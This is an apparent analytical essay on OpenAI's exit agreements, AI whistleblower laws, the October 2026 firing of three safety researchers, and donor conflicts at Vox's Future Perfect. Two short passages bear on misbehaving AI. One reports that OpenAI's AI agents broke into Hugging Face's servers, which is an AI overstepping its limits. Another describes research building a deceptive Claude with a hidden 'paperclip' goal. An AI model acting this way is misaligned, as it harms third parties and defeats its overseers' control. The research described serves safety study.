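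Gizmodo wrote that the documents "suggest Altman did know," which is a fair reading. X users went further in a note they attached to his post, writing that senior leaders, including Altman, were "very much aware" of the provisions (quoted in The Deep Dive's *Sam Altman Claims Ignorance on Equity Clawbacks But Data Says Otherwise*). The documents don't prove that, but they do show that he could have learned about the threat from something he had signed, which fits his admission that he should have known.

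In April 2025, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov made a stronger accusation, writing in a declaration that Altman "had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the exit agreements and how involved he was in them. The declaration accompanied a brief that twelve former employees had asked to file in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which Musk argued that the company had betrayed its nonprofit mission. OpenAI did not comment directly on the accusation, according to *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025).

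According to Futurism's description of Markov's declaration, Altman told staff at an all-hands meeting that he had not known about the clause, and Vox published the documents with his signature immediately afterward. This was probably the meeting of 22 May. If so, Altman repeated his denial in person four days after his post, when he'd had time to find out what he had signed.

But as far as press accounts show, Markov inferred the lie from those same documents, so the declaration is not independent evidence that Altman had read the clause. Markov also worked for Anthropic, a competitor, by the time he wrote it, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. The judge refused to accept the brief because it contained factual claims and did not help with the legal questions, so OpenAI didn't have to answer it in court.

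Musk's case went to trial in 2026, and Altman testified for about four hours on 12 May, according to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026). Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him whether he always told the truth. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," Altman answered, according to The Verge's live notes (Lopatto and Field, 2026). Molo then went through a list of people who had called Altman dishonest, including Sutskever and OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati. After more than ten minutes, the judge wanted him to move on. The questions Lopatto and Field recorded from this exchange were about Altman's honesty in general, not the exit agreements.

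The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman within two hours. Defense lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company, supported them and then sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Jurors could accept that argument without deciding whether Altman had told the truth about the equity clause.

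## What changed for AI lab staff who want to speak

OpenAI's May 2024 memo left most former employees free to criticize the company, but the public had no list of who had received the memo or who had signed the old agreement.

### Who was still bound?

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* was an attempt to find out which former employees had signed secret agreements never to criticize the company. A canary here is a statement that people can make only while they are free to make it, so its absence is a warning. The post listed former employees who might have signed, including at least 12 then working on AI policy and 6 on safety evaluations. Such an agreement would be a serious conflict of interest for people in those jobs.

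Jacob Hilton, who had signed and later received a release, replied that these jobs rarely involve publicly attacking a company and that some people might not have noticed the clause. Another commenter thought that even a safety evaluation might count as disparagement if it was especially critical of OpenAI.

Piper said in the discussion that she was "quite confident the contract has been widely retracted." She had spoken to about half a dozen former employees before the memo, and all later told her that OpenAI had released them. They had nothing obvious in common that would explain why OpenAI would release them but not most of the others. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not heard from the company, except people with mutual agreements, including Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders. People who signed before 2019 didn't always get an email, but OpenAI released them if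 they wrote to HR.

One reader objected that people still under the agreement couldn't say so. Piper answered that they would probably have contacted her anonymously, and that OpenAI had little to gain from secretly holding people to a contract it had publicly given up. Her answer is fairly convincing for ordinary staff who left after 2019, though people who left earlier had to know they could ask. Few people outside OpenAI were better placed to check than Piper, because so many former employees had already talked to her.

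### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former AI lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, including Kokotajlo and Saunders. The six anonymous signatories were all from OpenAI, and two of them had already left the company but still preferred not to be named twelve days after the memo. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

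The signatories argued that AI labs know a lot about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, they wrote, because those laws focus on illegal activity and many of the risks were not yet subject to regulation. They asked the labs for four commitments:

1. Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit."
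2. To give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organization.
3. To let them raise concerns in public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

A company would object most to employees publishing confidential information, since they might decide too quickly that the other channels had failed. The signatories agreed that employees should try an anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to be free to go to the public.

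They did not describe any particular incident, so readers had to trust that there was something to warn about. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* predicted that people's reactions would depend on their existing views of the AI safety movement. OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and had created an anonymous hotline. The company-run hotline meets only part of the second demand, because it doesn't reach a regulator or an independent organization.

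The staff deserve most of the credit for the letter. Platformer mentions Vox's reporting in connection with OpenAI's changes to its contracts, and the signatories don't mention Vox. The letter's first demand closely matches what Piper had reported, but Kokotajlo had refused the exit agreement himself and already knew what was in it.

### The SEC complaint

Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers also took the contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, which does not let companies stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from their lawyers, Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, alleges that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. It also alleges that staff needed the company's consent before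 giving confidential information to federal authorities, and that they had to keep the unlawful agreements secret and give up the financial rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for the improper ones, and make it tell past and current staff about their right to report. OpenAI's reforms in May did not necessarily protect it from a penalty. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality statement, even though KBR had agreed to change the wording and contact people who had signed it.

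A victory would still have done little for someone who wanted to tell a newspaper that OpenAI was reckless, because the SEC's rule protects communication with the SEC. AIWI, a group that campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, says it isn't publicly known whether the SEC took any action.

The Washington Post first reported the lawyers' letter, as ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* notes. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024) credits Vox with first obtaining and publishing the agreements, and the Post with reporting the complaint. The whistleblowers had given the SEC copies of the contracts, so their case didn't depend on either newsroom's reporting.

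### Letters from Congress

Vox's influence is easiest to trace in the letters that members of Congress sent to Altman that summer. Five senators sent the first, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), on 22 July. They asked whether OpenAI would promise not to enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements, citing Piper's second article in a footnote. They then asked whether it would give up other ways to penalize critics, such as excluding them from tender offers. Piper had called for such a promise two months earlier. The senators also cited Samuel's article and reporting from the New York Times and the Post.

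Grassley (2024), the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, wrote to OpenAI on 1 August. He requested copies of the revised agreements and asked how often employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities. He cited the Post and the right-to-warn letter, but not Vox. His staff had already requested records twice in July, and OpenAI had not yet provided them, according to a Post story reprinted in the Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

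A week later Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democrats from Massachusetts, named Piper and quoted her on the lifelong ban. They also asked which document would prevail if OpenAI's employee handbook allowed something that a contract forbade. The question was shrewd, because a company can announce a generous policy and leave a harsher contract in place. But they wrongly attributed Kokotajlo's remark that he had "lost confidence" in OpenAI to the right-to-warn letter, which doesn't contain the phrase.

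OpenAI told the first group of senators on 31 July that it had voided nondisparagement provisions for all current and former employees. In May it had made an exception for mutual agreements, so either it had since dropped the exception or "all" was an overstatement. Altman repeated the claim publicly the next day and said OpenAI had also voided its right to cancel vested equity, but he did not mention tender offers.

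### OpenAI's policy on raising concerns

OpenAI has also published its internal rules for staff who want to report a problem. AIWI says this came after the revelations about the company's nondisparagement clauses. On another page, AIWI dates the policy to April 2024, before those revelations, but the 2024 version on OpenAI's site is marked October. The hotline opened before Piper's first report, so her reporting can't have been the reason for it. OpenAI (2026) says it opened in April 2024, while Warren and Trahan cite an OpenAI letter that gives March.

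OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) let staff report violations of laws or company rules on AI safety, and the company promised not to retaliate. But if an employee thought a product launch was lawful but dangerous, OpenAI treated this as a concern about a business decision and referred it to the responsible team. This process was poorly suited to most of the worries in the right-to-warn letter.

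OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), dated 12 January, is considerably better on this point. Staff can now escalate any good-faith worry that an OpenAI model might cause harm, even if no rule has been broken, and the compliance team can take it to the board's safety committee. Staff may also go to a government agency or Congress without telling OpenAI first. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the policy the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. However, AIWI had given OpenAI detailed comments on the earlier version, so it was partly judging the results of its own advice.

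Other labs had been less open. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, xAI and Anthropic both said they had whistleblower policies but had not made them public. In *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, Drew reports that OpenAI's update followed similar steps by Anthropic, and links such policies to new laws in California and the European Union. The California law is the more likely cause of the 2026 revision, which came out eleven days after the law took effect and refers staff to the state's hotline.

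Neither version of the policy gives American staff a right to talk to journalists. The 2026 version lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct, and the company still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets. A source who gave Piper internal documents today would therefore break the rules unless the law protected the disclosure.

### The new laws

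California's SB 53, signed on 29 September 2025, includes whistleblower rules for companies that train the largest AI models. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, would cover more people. The table draws on the texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025).

| | SB 53 | Federal bill |
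|---|---|---|
| People protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Subject of the report | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's AI transparency rules | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to deal with a substantial danger, or a security gap that could let someone steal advanced AI |
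| Who may receive it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and certain colleagues able to investigate | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers, and colleagues able to act |
| Contracts | Companies may not use them to block protected reports | Employees cannot sign away their rights under the bill |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Not known to have left committee |

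Under SB 53, a danger counts as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a model escaping its developer's control. An employee who reports such a danger needs reasonable cause to believe it exists, but doesn't have to prove it. If the employee sues and shows that a protected report probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway.

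These rules don't cover many people at an AI lab. Legislators removed contractors from the bill before passing it, according to the California Legislature. An engineer with no safety duties can still report a violation under California's general whistleblower law, but a danger that breaks no law is harder to report. It is unclear whether SB 53 protects people after they leave, because its definition mentions only "an employee."

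If SB 53 had applied when OpenAI was using its old exit agreement, the company could not have used the contract to stop a safety researcher on its staff from warning the attorney general about a catastrophic danger. But the law would not have canceled the promise never to criticize OpenAI in the press. OpenAI itself released former employees from that promise in May 2024.

SB 53 won't give reporters much new material either. Employees' reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the attorney general only has to publish anonymized totals and summaries, starting in 2027.

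The federal bill would fill some of these gaps. It covers former employees and forbids employers to discriminate in the terms of "post-employment," a ban that might prevent them from excluding a critic from a tender offer. An employee who wins a claim could get their job back and twice their lost pay. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that employees need only act in good faith and don't have to prove that anyone broke the law. Luskin had earlier been a press contact for the SEC whistleblowers' law firm. AIWI wants Congress to add protection for people who go public after other channels fail, and an explicit ban on using confidentiality or nondisparagement agreements to discourage protected reports.

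Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists only one action on the bill, its referral to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

Vox deserves little direct credit for either measure. The legislature's analysts trace SB 53 to Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the expert group he convened afterward. The California Assembly lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors and Anthropic among its supporters. Schatz, who had cited Piper's reporting in 2024, cosponsored the federal bill, but Grassley, its lead sponsor, says he had been warning about restrictive nondisclosure agreements for over a decade.

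### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) said the researchers might have given some of the sensitive information to an outside AI safety organization. A week later, the three responded with an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) quotes their concern that news of the firings had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" until the week before.

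In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Chan (2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a July incident in which its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

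OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information." It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but it did not say what each person shared or which rule they broke. Without those details, outsiders can't judge who is right. OpenAI may have authorized the researchers to talk to METR but objected to something they disclosed.

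The new protections fit this case badly. METR is not a government authority, so SB 53 doesn't cover a report to it. The three would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI fired them partly for raising a catastrophic danger with their managers, but none is publicly known to have brought such a case.

The three dismissed employees could at least argue with OpenAI in public. In 2024 Saunders answered "no comment" when a reporter asked why he left, whereas they accused the company under their own names within about a week of the news. But their dismissal may still discourage current employees from speaking, since being fired can cost someone their salary and all their unvested equity even without an exit agreement.

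The terms on which they left are not publicly known, including whether OpenAI asked them to sign anything, whether it offered them severance, and what happened to their vested equity. The documents Piper published in 2024 allowed OpenAI to reduce a fired employee's vested units to zero. In August of that year, Altman said the company had voided its right to cancel vested equity. The Press Herald described this as a protection for former employees who had raised concerns or spoken out, but OpenAI says it fired these three for other reasons.

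## Money from an Anthropic investor and from OpenAI

While Vox was reporting on OpenAI's exit agreements, Future Perfect's largest known donor was an early investor in Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. Vox's parent company was also about to sign a deal with OpenAI.

The donor, James McClave, invested in Anthropic at least twice. The EA Forum's entry on the company lists him among the investors in its first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. A fuller version of the entry also lists him in the second round, in which Sam Bankman-Fried led a group that invested $580 million. When Bankman-Fried's family foundation made its grant to Future Perfect in August 2022, the section had money from two investors in that round.

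McClave works at the trading firm Jane Street, according to Sumability's *Biden-Backing Couple in AI and Crypto Donate Millions to Pro-Democrat Dark Money*. He first gave to Future Perfect in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so he can't have started giving to protect his investment. The first grant from his BEMC Foundation came in July 2021, about six weeks after Anthropic announced its first funding round.

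The size of McClave's stake isn't public. Vox put Anthropic's value at $4.1 billion in March 2023, and studioalpha's *The $2tn moral machine* gives $965 billion for May 2026. An investment of $1 million would have grown to about $235 million over that period if Anthropic had issued no new shares, but it issued many, so the real figure is lower. Still, if McClave has kept his shares, they are probably worth far more than the $5.5 million or so that BEMC is known to have given Future Perfect.

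Even so, the grants would be a poor way to make the shares more valuable. If the stake were worth $100 million and a flattering article raised Anthropic's value by 0.01%, McClave would gain $10,000. BEMC's grants to the section averaged almost $1.4 million a year. The more likely problem is that writers who know who pays for their jobs would go easy on Anthropic without being asked.

### Matthews's profile of Anthropic

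Vox published Matthews's long profile of Anthropic, *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, in July 2023. Anthropic had let him into its San Francisco offices that May. He had lunch with engineers and sat in on a meeting of the alignment team, which works on making AI systems do what people want. The profile quotes five of the company's seven founders. Anthropic also gave him an early look at its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of people with no shares in the company who would eventually choose three of its five directors.

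At the meeting, the researcher Evan Hubinger described a plan to build a deliberately deceptive version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It would have one goal that users knew about and a hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to find out whether standard training would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, warned Hubinger not to assume the answer. The scene illustrated Anthropic's main argument for building powerful models, which is that researchers need them in order to learn how they go wrong.

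Matthews took this argument seriously but had doubts. He wrote that a company saying it must raise billions for safety research could seem "more than a little self-serving." Anthropic's leaders thought they were doing little to drive a race because they released models later than OpenAI did. Matthews replied that although Pepsi is behind Coca-Cola, Coca-Cola would charge more and advertise less if Pepsi didn't exist.

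He also quoted people who thought Anthropic's strategy was a mistake. David Krueger, a computer scientist at Cambridge, said the company trusted testing too much, because a deceptive model might pass the tests. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, a former Future Perfect fellow, worried that Anthropic's wish to be seen as a top lab would push it to release more advanced models.

One of Matthews's comparisons favored OpenAI over Anthropic, which an investor in Anthropic is unlikely to have asked for. OpenAI had promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had championed that promise when he worked at OpenAI, but Anthropic had not made the same promise. His co-founder Jack Clark told Matthews that he was skeptical of such measures because "the incentives of corporations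 are horrendously warped, including ours."

Matthews was kinder at the end, writing that he would have started a private company too, given the alternatives, though he asked whether private interests should be paying for such important work. Some of the most flattering claims came from Anthropic's own staff. One engineer said the company had built something as capable as ChatGPT by May 2022 and held it back because it couldn't release it safely.

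Reporters who get this much access often become somewhat sympathetic. Piper's 2019 interview with OpenAI's founders was also comfortable, though McClave had no known stake in OpenAI. The profile is therefore weak evidence that McClave's money softened the coverage, and its criticisms are fairly good evidence that Matthews felt free to write unfavorably.

Matthews may also have come close to the story Piper broke ten months later. He asked Anthropic's founders why they had left OpenAI, and found their answers "usually very broad and vague." Piper later said that Anthropic's leaders probably had agreements with OpenAI that barred each side from criticizing the other. If so, the founders may have been unable to answer Matthews frankly or to tell him why. They may also have been vague just to be polite about former colleagues.

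### The wording of the disclosures

In the profile, Matthews named McClave as an investor in Anthropic and added in parentheses that McClave's foundation paid for part of Future Perfect. He also disclosed the grant from Bankman-Fried's foundation. Readers could therefore identify the donor, but the note came more than a thousand words into the article and gave no amounts. BEMC had made its last promised payment that June, between Matthews's visit and publication, so the section would soon need a new grant.

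Matthews also wrote that he recognized many of Anthropic's staff from effective altruism conferences he had attended for Future Perfect. This familiarity may have mattered more than the grant, because it is harder to criticize people you know than a company your donor owns shares in.

Vox worded the note differently in a later interview with Amanda Askell, the philosopher who wrote most of the document that sets out Claude's character and values. It said that BEMC funded part of the section, that the foundation's "major funder is also an early investor in Anthropic," and that "They don't have editorial input into our content." This version is more explicit about editorial control but omits McClave's name, so readers have to look up who is behind BEMC. Claude's document came out in January 2026, which suggests that BEMC was still funding part of Future Perfect more than a year after its last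 recorded grant.

On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, a podcast critical of the AI industry, Alex Hanna read the note aloud, said "Sure," and moved on. The sarcasm is understandable, since Vox can't prove that a donor has no influence just by saying so. But the note still served its purpose by giving skeptical readers something specific to question.

In August 2026 Vox published an article about how people who got rich from AI give their money away. It opened with Amodei as a 26-year-old doctoral student at Princeton, thinking about what his money should do. AInauten's *Rise of the AI-ristocracy*, a summary with added comment, objects that the same people cause the disruption and then choose which of its effects to soften. McClave is also one of these donors, on a smaller scale. Readers of the Vox article needed to know that an Anthropic investor supports Future Perfect and that the section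 benefits from the kind of giving the article describes.

Such conflicts will probably become more common. All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees have committed shares that could be worth billions, according to Fortune (2026). If even a small part of that money goes to journalism, other newsrooms will have to explain similar ties.

Vox discloses more about McClave than its written rule requires, since the rule covers only current grants from the company in the story or investments involving it. No grant from Anthropic to Vox is publicly known. But a note on every article about Anthropic would still miss articles about OpenAI. The two companies compete for customers, staff and investors, so someone who owns part of Anthropic may benefit when OpenAI looks bad. Piper's May 2024 reports were accurate about the contracts, and they also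 suited the financial interests of her section's largest known donor. Readers of those reports had as much reason to want to know about McClave as readers of the Anthropic profile.

### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024, two months after Piper's reports, Oliver Habryka said publicly that Anthropic had also asked departing staff for secret promises not to criticize it. Habryka had earlier raised doubts on LessWrong about OpenAI's contract. Anthropic had put the promise in some of its severance agreements, along with a clause that barred people from revealing it. At least one employee reportedly objected to the promise, and Anthropic refused to drop it.

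Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, replied that the company had recognized that using these agreements routinely, "even in these narrow cases," conflicted with its mission. He said it had been removing the terms from its standard contracts. He added that people who had signed were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the promise against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

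McCandlish also expressed regret that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka called this a "straightforward lie." Neel Nanda, who had signed one, confirmed that his agreement was "very explicit" that he could not discuss its existence or terms, and said Anthropic had since released him. McCandlish's description was therefore wrong for at least some of the agreements.

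| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to sign | Departing staff in general | Some departing staff, as part of a severance deal |
| What a person lost by refusing | Possibly all their vested equity | The severance deal |
| Criticizing the company | Forbidden for life | Forbidden |
| Saying that the agreement existed | Forbidden | Forbidden, at least in some agreements |
| How the public found out | Piper's reports, based on leaked documents | Habryka's statement, which Anthropic then largely confirmed |
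| What the company did | Released most former staff from the promise | Let people say they had signed, and promised not to enforce it against safety concerns |

OpenAI's contract was considerably worse for signers than Anthropic's. Nobody appears to have shown that Anthropic threatened anyone's vested equity, and Anthropic seems to have asked fewer people to sign. But the secrecy could mislead outsiders in the same way.

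McCandlish's assurance was also narrower than OpenAI's release, since his promise not to enforce the agreements covered only people raising safety concerns. Someone who wanted to complain about Anthropic's management or business deals would have needed a full release like Nanda's.

Future Perfect does not appear to have investigated these agreements as it did OpenAI's. Piper had written that the other leading AI labs had no policies like OpenAI's. That still seems true if she meant taking away vested equity. But readers could easily have concluded that people who left Anthropic were free to talk, and some of them weren't. That misunderstanding would have favored a company in which a donor to the section had invested.

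The donor may explain the difference in coverage, but there are better explanations. People who had signed Anthropic's agreements couldn't safely tell a reporter about them, and the terms were less shocking. Anthropic also acknowledged the practice after Habryka described it, so there was less to uncover. Even so, Vox had just explained to its readers why secret promises of silence matter at an AI lab, and a prominent follow-up on Anthropic would have been useful to them.

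### Vox Media's deal with OpenAI

On 29 May 2024, a week after Piper's second report, Vox's parent company, Vox Media, announced a partnership with OpenAI. The agreement runs for several years and lets OpenAI train its models on Vox Media's archives, according to Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024). OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024) says that ChatGPT would draw on Vox Media's journalism, credit its sites and send readers to them. In return, Vox Media could use OpenAI's technology in its own products, including a gift-finding tool and its system for targeting ads.

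The companies did not disclose the financial terms, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Strikes Licensing Deals With The Atlantic and Vox Media* (2024). So outsiders can't compare the payment with BEMC's grants. OpenAI had already signed licensing deals with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and the Financial Times, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI partners with The Atlantic and The Verge publisher Vox Media*.

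In the announcement, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, welcomed the chance to help audiences while "amplifying the work of journalists." A month earlier, Lightcap had signed one of the exit agreements Piper reported on.

Vox Media's president, Pam Wasserstein, told the company's journalists about the OpenAI deal by Slack and email moments before Axios published the news, according to TechCrunch's *‘What’s in it for us?’ journalists ask as publications sign content deals* (2024). The Vox Media Union said the same day that it had "serious concerns about this partnership," which it thought could harm its members. CCStartup's *Journalists deeply troubled by OpenAI's content deals with Vox, The Atlantic* (2024) reports that the union also raised ethical and environmental concerns about generative AI.

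During contract talks that March, staff at New York Magazine, which Vox Media also owned, had proposed standards for using AI. In the New York Magazine Union's *STATEMENT* (2024), they said they had not known that a deal with OpenAI was under consideration. A tentative contract in February 2025 committed the magazine's managers to be open about their editorial use of AI and to protect writers' voices and likenesses, according to Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2025). These terms cover the magazine's use of AI and do not address Vox's freedom to report on OpenAI.

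#### Did the deal affect Vox's reporting?

A multi-year agreement covering so many sites probably took more than a week to negotiate, so Vox Media's executives were likely in talks with OpenAI when Vox published the leaked documents. If so, they had an obvious reason to want the articles delayed or toned down. But Vox published Piper's second report about three days after she found Altman's signatures, which left little time to interfere, and the article was damaging to OpenAI's chief executive. This is good evidence that the executives did not interfere.

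It is weaker evidence about the writers, because journalists can't be influenced by a deal they don't know about, and their surprise on 29 May suggests that few of them had known. OpenAI also went ahead with the partnership a week after one of its new partner's sites gave it very bad publicity, so it doesn't seem to have made friendly coverage a condition.

Vox's later articles are a better test of how the deal affected writers, and several criticized OpenAI. Piper asked fairly gentle questions about OpenAI's restructuring in late 2024, and Bryan Walsh attacked its video generator much more harshly in 2025. But opinion pieces like Walsh's are cheap to publish and unlikely to get a publisher sued. An executive worried about the partnership would have more reason to discourage another investigation based on confidential documents, and if Vox dropped one, outsiders would probably never hear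 about it.

#### Who holds the contract now?

The 2026 sales split up the sites the deal covered. Vox and New York Magazine went to Lupa Systems. Roush (2026) reports in *The Verge is sold to Penske Media* that The Verge and other sites went to another publisher, Penske, in June.

It is not publicly known whether the OpenAI contract went to Lupa's company, to Penske, or was divided between them, which affects whether Vox still has a tie to disclose. Either way, Vox's current disclosure rule fits the deal poorly because a licensing contract is neither a grant nor an investment, so Vox would have to rely on its looser general conflict-of-interest policy. Even if Vox no longer earns anything from the deal, OpenAI may still have models trained on Vox's articles.

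### Which tie gives Vox more reason to hold back?

McClave's money probably gives Future Perfect's writers and editors a stronger motive than OpenAI's does. It pays for their section in particular, and they could lose colleagues or their own jobs if BEMC stopped giving. OpenAI's money went to the parent company, and there is no sign that any was set aside for Future Perfect. Many journalists at Vox Media disliked the deal, and some may have wanted to show that it hadn't made them soft on OpenAI.

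Vox Media's executives were in nearly the opposite position, because BEMC's grants were tiny next to the company's other business, while OpenAI offered money and technology when the company badly needed new revenue. An investment by Penske in 2023 valued Vox Media at about $500 million, roughly half its value in 2015, according to Axios' *Vox Media sells podcast biz, some publishing brands to James Murdoch's Lupa* (2026). AdExchanger's *What remains of Vox Media is getting bought by Penske Media Corp* lists the OpenAI deal among the company's attempts to make up for lost Google traffic. It also lists six rounds of layoffs from December 2024 to January 2026. Executives under that pressure might not interfere with an article, but they decide how much to spend on reporters and on lawyers to check leaked documents.

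Vox could reduce the conflict from the BEMC grant without giving up the money by assigning investigations of Anthropic, and perhaps of OpenAI, to reporters and editors outside Future Perfect whose salaries don't depend on BEMC. Those investigations would lose some expertise, because the people with the best sources at AI labs have tended to work for Future Perfect. Reassigning stories wouldn't remove the conflict from the parent company's deal with OpenAI, since everyone at Vox worked for Vox Media. Publishing the contracts themselves, as Vox did in May 2024, protected readers of its OpenAI stories more than any note about the partnership could have.

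## Whether donors shape the coverage

Future Perfect's largest known donor owned part of Anthropic, which gave the section's writers a reason to hold back criticism of the company. Nobody appears to have shown that they did, or that any donor asked Vox to change an article about AI. But a donor can influence a section without asking for anything, in ways that a rule against interfering with articles would not prevent. A rich person who worries about AI can pay to expand a newsroom whose writers already share that worry. Its editors then hire more people with similar interests, and the whole staff knows that some of their jobs depend on the next grant. Even if they all report honestly, readers will see more about the donor's concerns, and perhaps less about the donor's mistakes, than they would have without the money.

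That is the most persuasive argument against donor funding, but few critics have applied it to Vox's reporting on AI risk. Adam Johnson's *How Vox's new Silicon Valley-funded ‘Abundance’ vertical* (2025), which first ran at The Real News Network and then at Radio Free, is the most detailed criticism of Vox's donors, but it is about a newer section on economic growth. Others object to the way money shapes AI journalism in general. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that reporters who quote warnings about AI should tell readers who funds the people giving them. Weiss-Blatt quotes Piper on the history of effective altruism but doesn't accuse Vox of anything.

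Donors could affect coverage by giving orders, by influencing which topics a newsroom covers or whom it employs, or by making reporters cautious for fear of losing the next grant. The evidence on these forms of influence is very uneven.

### Orders from donors

An order from a donor would probably leave evidence, such as an email, a grant agreement that lists particular stories, or a former employee's account. No such evidence about Future Perfect has become public. The routine Piper described to Wiblin and Harris in 2019 did not involve donors. On most days, she said, she sent her editor about three story ideas and he chose one or two.

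Several of the section's leading figures have left, and none has reported interference by donors. This is somewhat reassuring, because former employees are the most likely to reveal it. But Matthews and Walsh both went to work for a grant-maker, so they have little reason to embarrass funders.

Research on other newsrooms suggests that donors rarely tell journalists what to write. *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (Scott, Bunce and Wright, 2019) draws on 74 interviews from 2017 with staff at ten foundations, thirteen nonprofit outlets that cover international news, and nine organizations that pass foundation money to journalists. One of the foundations was Rockefeller, a year before its grant to Vox. The foundations generally did not try to control the reporting. Many wanted to change policy or behavior, and they thought readers would trust independent journalism more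 than paid content. But the paper also cites research by Anya Schiffrin in which journalists described interference, with donors phoning to suggest a story or complain about one already in print.

A larger survey had similar results. *Journalism and Philanthropy* (Preston, Rosenstiel and colleagues, 2023) surveyed funders, nonprofit newsrooms and for-profit newsrooms, the category Vox falls into. Of the for-profit newsrooms, 83% said they never showed funders an article before publication, and about three-quarters said they had never made changes because of a funder's comments.

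However, 28% of them had been offered money for stories on a particular issue, and 79% of those had accepted, usually because the project seemed worthwhile or the newsroom already had it in mind. Donors can influence coverage through such offers, with little need to give orders. According to NORC's *Journalism and Philanthropy* (2023), an earlier summary of the same survey, 64% of funders had nothing in writing about their part in a newsroom's content decisions.

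The survey in Media Impact Funders' *Journalism and Philanthropy* (2023) is at best a rough guide to Vox. Its 138 for-profit newsrooms were not a random sample. About half had annual budgets below $500,000, and only about 1% covered national or global news. Foundations that support journalism paid for the survey. One was Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of John Arnold, who later funded Vox's growth section.

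### Choice of topics

Journalism scholars distinguish between operational autonomy, which is control over daily editorial work, and allocative autonomy, which is control over what a newsroom spends its resources on. An editorial firewall mainly protects operational autonomy, but a restricted grant affects allocative autonomy.

To find out whether grants changed Future Perfect's topics, someone would have to count its articles by subject before and after each grant, then compare the counts with those of a similar outlet without grants. Nobody appears to have published such a count. AI risk was on the section's agenda from launch day, so the known dates don't suggest that donors introduced it to the subject.

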